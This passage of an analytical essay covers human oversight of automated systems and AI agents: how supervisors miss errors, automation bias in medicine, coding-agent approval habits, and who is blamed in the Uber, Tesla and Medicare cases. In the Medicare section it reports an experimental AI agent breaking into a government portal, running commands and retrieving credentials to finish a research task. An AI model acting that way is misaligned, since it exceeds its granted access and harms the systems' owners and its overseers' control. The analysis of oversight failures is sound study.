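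Whether an answer is adequate depends on what the person needs it for. Véliz and colleagues imagine a patient whose doctor recommends chemotherapy on the advice of an opaque program. The program may rank a longer life above less pain, while the patient would choose the opposite. If neither she nor her doctor can see this, she may agree to a treatment that conflicts with her values. Durán and Jongsma would have the program list several suitable treatments, and would make sure she learns their risks and side effects. This would help her choose without an explanation of the program's calculations, as long as the list includes the treatment she would have wanted.

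If a bank's program refuses someone a loan because it used the wrong income, she can correct the error only if she learns that her income was the reason. A convincing but wrong explanation would be worse than none, because she might spend months correcting a figure that had nothing to do with the refusal.

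## Whether supervisors notice and correct errors

A hospital can let doctors reject a program's answer, and a carmaker can give drivers a brake pedal, but neither can tell from this how often people will step in when the machine is wrong. To correct an error, a supervisor has to get several steps right in a row. Experiments show that people often fail at one of them, though they do much better at some tasks than at others.

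### The steps between an error and its correction

Suppose a woman in a control room supervises delivery robots, and one of them rolls into the path of a lorry. To prevent the crash, she has to be watching that robot and recognise that it has made a mistake. She has to know the right response, since stopping in the middle of the road may be worse than speeding up. She also has to have enough time and the authority to intervene, and act on them.

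The probabilities below are invented. Each assumes that she has completed the earlier steps.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the robot | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detects the error | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Knows the right response | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Has time and authority | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Acts | 0.95 | 0.43 |

She is fairly good at every step, yet she prevents fewer than half of the crashes. A perfect stop button, which would raise the last figure to 1, would increase the share she prevents to only 45%. A display that raised detection to 0.9 would increase it to 55%. If she had to watch so many robots that her chance of attending to the right one fell to 0.3, she would prevent only 14% of crashes.

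A second supervisor with the same chances of noticing and correcting an error would raise the overall chance of correction from 43% to about 68%, but only if the two failed independently. In practice, both may be looking at the same misleading screen, or each may assume that the other is watching.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designs that make most of these steps possible, but this requirement doesn't determine how often people will complete them.

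### The ironies of automation

A better machine may leave its supervisor less prepared to correct it. Bainbridge (1983) explained this in *Ironies of Automation* with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, leaving operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These often include taking over when something goes wrong.

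Operators who only monitor a process lose the skills they need to correct it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only monitoring, an operator may be a beginner again, and she has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and is harder to control than usual. She also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge adds that early automated plants may have depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

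Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display that rarely changed for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

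Finally, a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", but that overstates the problem, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, and a supervisor may know something that the computer doesn't. A dispatcher who couldn't plan routes for 200 vans can still see that one route crosses a bridge that closed this morning. But without an easy check or extra information, she has little basis for disagreeing with the computer.

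Rare errors also make an override more likely to be wrong. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, and its supervisor wrongly overrides one correct decision in 1,000. Over 10,000 decisions, she will make about ten wrong overrides and have one chance to catch a real mistake. If the program becomes ten times more reliable, she will make about a hundred wrong overrides for each real mistake she could catch. Her overrides may still be worthwhile if a wrong one causes only a short delay.

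Bainbridge suggests giving operators some time at the controls in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. She wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant.

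### Drivers who see the hazard and still hit it

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls a car's failure "silent" if the driver gets no alert and has to detect it herself. The article gives the 2016 Tesla crash as an example.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In the main test, 76 of them supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the drivers had to avoid. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent these crashes.

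Inattention can also cause such crashes, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, but these drivers were looking. They apparently expected the car to deal with the object, so they did not realise that they had to act. All those who crashed were among the drivers who trusted the car highly, and some never put their hands on the wheel. A camera that checks where a driver is looking therefore cannot show whether the driver realises that they have to act.

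The other 55 drivers avoided the object, so the experiment does not show that people are useless as supervisors. Drivers may also feel safer on a test track than on a motorway. A bag is less alarming than a car, and the drivers reacted sooner to the car.

When automation can detect its own problems, it can alert supervisors so that they don't have to notice the problems themselves. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, the car could signal the driver to take over while she was reading a text. She then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Pressing a pedal shows that she has responded, but not that she has understood the traffic around her. Bainbridge's operators took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for their plant, though a road is usually simpler.

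Engineers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives while the computer monitors and steps in when an eye tracker shows that she is distracted. This way, she keeps practising her driving.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor usually has more time than a driver, but she may still follow a program's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

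| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have seen how much experience helped. The experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but it does not show how often they would make errors with a real product, which might give wrong advice less often.

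Training does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

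The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

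The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and in that study wrong recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than they had been without advice.

Following wrong advice is automation bias only if the doctor has evidence against it. If she cannot judge a case herself and the program is usually right, it may be reasonable for her to follow it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors often kept or worsened their answers after a model gave a biased response. These diseases are so rare that some of the doctors may have had little basis for disagreeing. (The estimate of the effect is also very imprecise.)

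A warning about a particular answer may help supervisors catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI received recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the other models helped detect the errors, and if they shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green.

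*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging randomised trial, in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, though they often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. They identified most hallucinations, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. Together, the cardiologists and AMIE made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

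### Screeners who ignored a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that people can catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a program gives them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the staff saw with those the program should have shown.

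The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The decisions were real and nobody had planted the errors, so the evidence is more realistic than that from most experiments. It does not show that the staff caught every miscalculated score, and the comparison could not reveal cases where a correctly calculated score was wrong about a child.

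The staff knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records, so a strangely low score could conflict with what they already knew. They were also used to making this decision themselves. A radiologist who sees the program's suggestion before forming her own opinion has less to compare it with.

### When people improve on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments therefore partly test whether people override the AI when they should and accept its output otherwise.

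People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The second difference varied with the task and with whether the people or the AI were better at it.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
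|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the people made the AI's results worse. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

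This is a problem for anyone who relies on overrides, because organisations often buy software that is better at the task than their staff. But average accuracy can hide differences in how much errors matter. A supervisor who wrongly changes ten minor decisions but prevents one death lowers the average and may still be worth keeping.

People in these experiments may also have had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answer after each case. In those 10, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.12), while in the others they tended to do worse (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations. None of the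 studies compared similar groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test the effect of feedback.

If they are right, whether a supervisor can improve depends partly on whether she learns, in her job, how her decisions turned out. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she should have overridden the model. A radiologist learns the biopsy result weeks later, if someone tells her. In Robbins's example of the prisoner labelled "high risk", the official never finds out whether the label was correct.

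### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents can ask for so many decisions that supervising them becomes a habit. Most of the data concern coding agents, which write software and run commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

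Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, said that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

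Not every interruption is a correction. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records can't show how many errors users missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed, or more skilled, from the start. On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, but that works only when it notices its own uncertainty.

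In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for many customers, replacing most approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends this decision with data showing that users had approved 97% of the requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users missed errors, since most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

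Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command they reviewed. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers did especially badly on the 116 commands the check missed, rejecting only six, or about 5%. Having a person review every command as well would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

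Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and its testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. But low stakes do not explain the decline within a session as well, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who checks every line of a new program may still have let the agent read a file of passwords while writing it.

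Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much the developers used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about several risky kinds of action.

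The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample of developers, and it can't show whether the careless approvals did any harm. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest why people approve so readily. One participant had worried about permissions at first, but paid less attention as the requests became familiar. Another often approved them in a rush to finish something.

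People seem to supervise an agent's direction more closely than its individual actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to act. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because the user may have changed her mind. But judging a plan depends on what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does, and she sees far fewer plans than commands.

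### What rules can expect of an override

Ben Green (2022) concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms in the ways that government policies require, although lawmakers often assume that a human supervisor will make an algorithm safe. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that because people mostly cannot provide this oversight, the policies give agencies an excuse to use faulty algorithms without fixing them.

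The Allegheny County study's findings are more encouraging, but they are consistent with Green's proposal. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. A hotline with experienced staff who have information besides the algorithm's score might pass this review, but an agency that gave one clerk a thousand scores a day probably wouldn't.

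Good results in a developer's tests may also be weak evidence that operators catch errors. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points out that armies test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators wrongly distrust its suggestions, for example because a legitimate target stands next to something that looks like a school bus, the developers may change the display until the operators agree. The weapon and its operators then score better, but the operators' agreement is weaker evidence of their judgement because the developers designed the display to produce it. To find out whether the operators still exercise judgement, testers would have to show them wrong suggestions too.

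This evidence weakens, but does not refute, the view that a person must decide or be able to stop each serious act. A person can plausibly serve as Amoroso and Tamburrini's "fail-safe actor" when she makes few decisions, has time for them and knows things the machine doesn't. That is much less plausible when she is giving her fiftieth approval of the afternoon, or is a driver who has to recover from a failure that came without warning. Amoroso and Tamburrini's other arguments don't depend on her catching errors. Someone who dies in an attack may be owed a human judgement even if the human judges no better than a machine would, but an operator who approves out of habit doesn't make that judgement.

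The tracking and tracing account is compatible with these results because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the supervisor as part of the system. If a driver would look at a stationary car and still not brake, the driver and their own car together fail to respond to a good reason to stop. The results also support their claim that better automation can mean more human control. But a second machine that catches the first one's errors could also be tracking the wrong thing, so someone has to test it for that.

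Wood's view gains the most support, because a limit set in advance works even when nobody is paying attention. But people who tire of approving actions one at a time may also stop setting limits carefully. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. They think monitoring is the hardest to keep up, which is partly why they want the supervisor to set an agent's terms beforehand.

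An institution that still relies on overrides can test them by occasionally inserting a known error and counting how many supervisors catch it. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often would teach its operator to distrust it. A hospital could reduce this risk by telling its radiologists that some suggestions are tests and showing them the right answer immediately after each one. Showing them the answers would also provide the feedback that most of the experiments left out. But the hospital would have to insert the tests rarely and without warning, because radiologists who expect an error in every tenth scan will look harder than usual.

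## Who is held responsible when harm occurs

Someone who fails to catch a machine's error may be held responsible for it, even if most people in her place would have missed it too. Whether she should be depends on whether "responsible" means owing compensation, which the law can require of someone blameless, or deserving blame.

The tracing condition requires a person who is in a position to understand both the system and her own responsibility for what it does. This gives a rough idea of who should answer for harm. Meeting the condition doesn't make her guilty, but if nobody meets it, it is hard to say whom a victim's family could fairly blame.

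### Blame when a driver and a car share control

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans to read about hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver who watched and could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the person watches, while Toyota's Guardian system reverses the roles.

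In some stories the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever swerved, and it made no reliable difference whether that was the person or the machine. In other stories the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Both had then made a mistake, and participants blamed the person more:

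| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the person (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Simple stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. The car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories that look like newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. As study 4, with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference is in the same direction every time, but its size varies a lot. In the sample that best represents the US public, it was under three points, and both drivers scored above 60.

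In the first study, participants blamed a machine that drove towards the pedestrian less if its supervisor was a person (57 points) than if its supervisor was another machine (68 points), although it had done exactly the same thing. Awad and Levine infer that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and car fail, and that federal safety rules may have to make up for this. But their participants knew that nobody had really died and, unlike a jury, did not hear weeks of evidence.

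Newer studies fit this pattern. In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility among the driver of a partially automated car, the car and its manufacturer. Participants recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed her most. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) compared a human driver with a fully automated car in difficult situations, and people blamed the automated car more. If both results hold outside the laboratory, a carmaker can reduce its share of the blame by putting a person in the driver's seat, even if she can do little to prevent a crash.

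### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Much of the blame fell on them rather than on whoever designed the light.

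To show that someone is in a moral crumple zone, one must establish both that she had little control and that she took blame that belonged to others. A person who had substantial control can also take blame that belonged to others. Blame can also shift from a person to a system. Awad and Levine mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores when they release defendants, so that the score takes the blame if a defendant commits another crime.

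### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

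| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes that she is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon expects her to travel along the next lane |
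| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the operator to act during the pause. The car did not signal to the operator that the pause had begun. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking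 whenever Uber's software was driving.

The car had enough room to stop. It was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, travelling at 45 mph. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 73 feet to stop once the brakes were on. An attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 170 feet in total. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably further than the video shows.

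Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

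Investigators also found safety failures at Uber. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras recorded what operators did, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. It had no adequate way to assess risks and too few people with a background in safety management. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. The NTSB still named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failures, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. By law, the NTSB's findings do not assign fault or blame.

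Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This case is only partly a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had real control. She had a brake pedal, a clear instruction to watch the road and probably enough time to react. It does fit Elish's pattern in that she alone faced charges, although other people had made her failure both more likely and more dangerous.

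Several people probably met the tracing condition. Even if Vasquez knew nothing about the one-second pause, she knew that her job existed because the software could fail, and that she would have to answer for not watching. The engineers who designed the pause knew that it left her to handle the emergency. Whoever cut the second operator could have asked how well one person can stay attentive on the same loop night after night. So the Tempe crash didn't leave a responsibility gap, although the courts dealt with only one of the people who could be held responsible.

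### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In the second case, a jury found the maker partly at fault. In 2019 a man was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

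The driver settled with the families. Tesla went to trial and argued that he alone was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let people use it elsewhere, and had encouraged drivers to expect too much of it. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

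The jury valued the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, which she refused to do in February 2026.

Awad and Levine had expected juries to be lenient toward carmakers in crashes like this, where the driver and the car both fail. This jury was not lenient toward Tesla, although it assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of the responsibility. One verdict can't refute their prediction, and most such claims never reach a jury.

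Tesla's 33% liability determines how much of the compensation it owes, but doesn't measure how much anyone at Tesla is to blame for the death. The punitive damages come closer to blame, because Florida law reserves them for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. But the jury imposed them on the company, not on individual employees, so shareholders bear the cost.

The tracing condition concerns people. The driver knew he was supposed to supervise the car, and he testified that he had trusted it too much. If he had enough information to know better, he met both parts of the condition. If Tesla's warnings were as poor as the plaintiffs claimed, he may have met only the second. The people at Tesla who decided where Autopilot would work were in a position to understand its limits, and it is hard to believe they didn't expect to answer for crashes. I therefore think the condition is met on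 Tesla's side, though the verdict doesn't identify anyone there. The case closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the carmaker and its overconfident customer.

### Deciding who answers before the crash

The lawsuit over the Key Largo crash took years, and its outcome depended on how one jury judged the evidence. Legislators can instead decide in advance who will be held responsible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that can drive themselves without anyone watching the road. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

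Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and a company has taken responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". It will often be the manufacturer, and it must show that it has the competence and money for the role. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge her with offences for how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time, and once that time is up she is responsible for the driving again. In a vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on duties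 that the user-in-charge would otherwise have.

If an authorised car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the software or suspend its authorisation. Compensation works separately. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim can be paid even if no one has established who that was.

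Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it withholds relevant safety information from the regulator or gives it false information. The penalty is higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result, and managers can also be prosecuted. Naming a company tells the public whom to sue or fine, but it doesn't identify a person who understands the car. These offences do more than the rest of the Act to make harm traceable to such a person, because a manager who can go to prison over the safety file has a strong reason to find out what is in it.

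The Act removes the moral crumple zone for the user-in-charge but not for everyone in a driver's seat. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. Vasquez and the driver in Key Largo both had to do this, so in Britain they would still have a driver's full responsibility. However, the Act makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation, which may prevent in some drivers the overconfidence that contributed to the Florida crash.

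### The Medicare portal

The third case involves an experimental OpenAI agent, with no driver or inattentive supervisor. In June 2026 the agent was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses such questions to train its models to find and analyse published information. The model was for internal use only and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

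When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We did not intend for this activity to occur."

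Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to show who knew what:

- **19 June, Australian time.** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. It was reviewing old training runs because other OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems.
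- **11 September.** The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the break-in and its response.

A parliamentary committee on AI held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with another apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the break-in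 might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

His explanation for the delay is weak. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the company later said the agent had retrieved some. Even after four weeks of checking, the account given to the government was wrong on a point that matters a great deal to a security team.

Kwon answered for the company in the sense that he explained, apologised and took questions. Nothing in the accounts of the hearing suggests that he had any part in running the agent, so his appearance doesn't show that the tracing condition was met. It is uncertain whether anyone met it for the break-in, but I lean towards thinking that somebody at OpenAI met both parts. The people who ran the agent must have known that they would have to answer for what it did on other organisations' websites. It is harder to say whether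 they were in a position to understand that it might break into one, since the attack on Hugging Face came a month later. But they were running an experimental model without its full safeguards, which exist because models sometimes do things that nobody asked for.

Responsibility for the delay is much easier to trace. By 12 August the security team knew what the agent had done and whose portal it was, so whoever then decided to wait can fairly be blamed, however unpredictable the agent was. The delay may still have been legal. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

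In November, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including mandatory reporting and a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a company would commit this offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful activity and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Albanese also promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

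Such an offence would tie liability more closely to blame than a compensation scheme does, because a company that took proper care would be innocent. But prosecutors presumably wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in or expected that particular one, and they could convict a company without finding out which of its employees decided to run the agent without its full safeguards.

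## How users' trust changes with experience

The driver in Key Largo testified that he had trusted his Tesla too much. People learn what a system can do by using it, so experience should correct such mistakes. But it can also leave them trusting a system less than it deserves, or still trusting it after it has got worse.

### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Her trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which the paper calls "distrust", is trust that falls short of them.

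Trusting automation too much or too little can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A driver can have the right amount of trust in her car on average and still be badly calibrated, for instance if she trusts it too little on motorways and too much in town. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific, so that it varies with the function, the moment and the situation. They also want it to have good resolution, which is lacking when someone trusts a program that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

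People can base their trust on three kinds of information:

- **Performance:** what the system does, and how reliably it has done it so far.
- **Process:** how the system works, and whether that suits the situation.
- **Purpose:** why the designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

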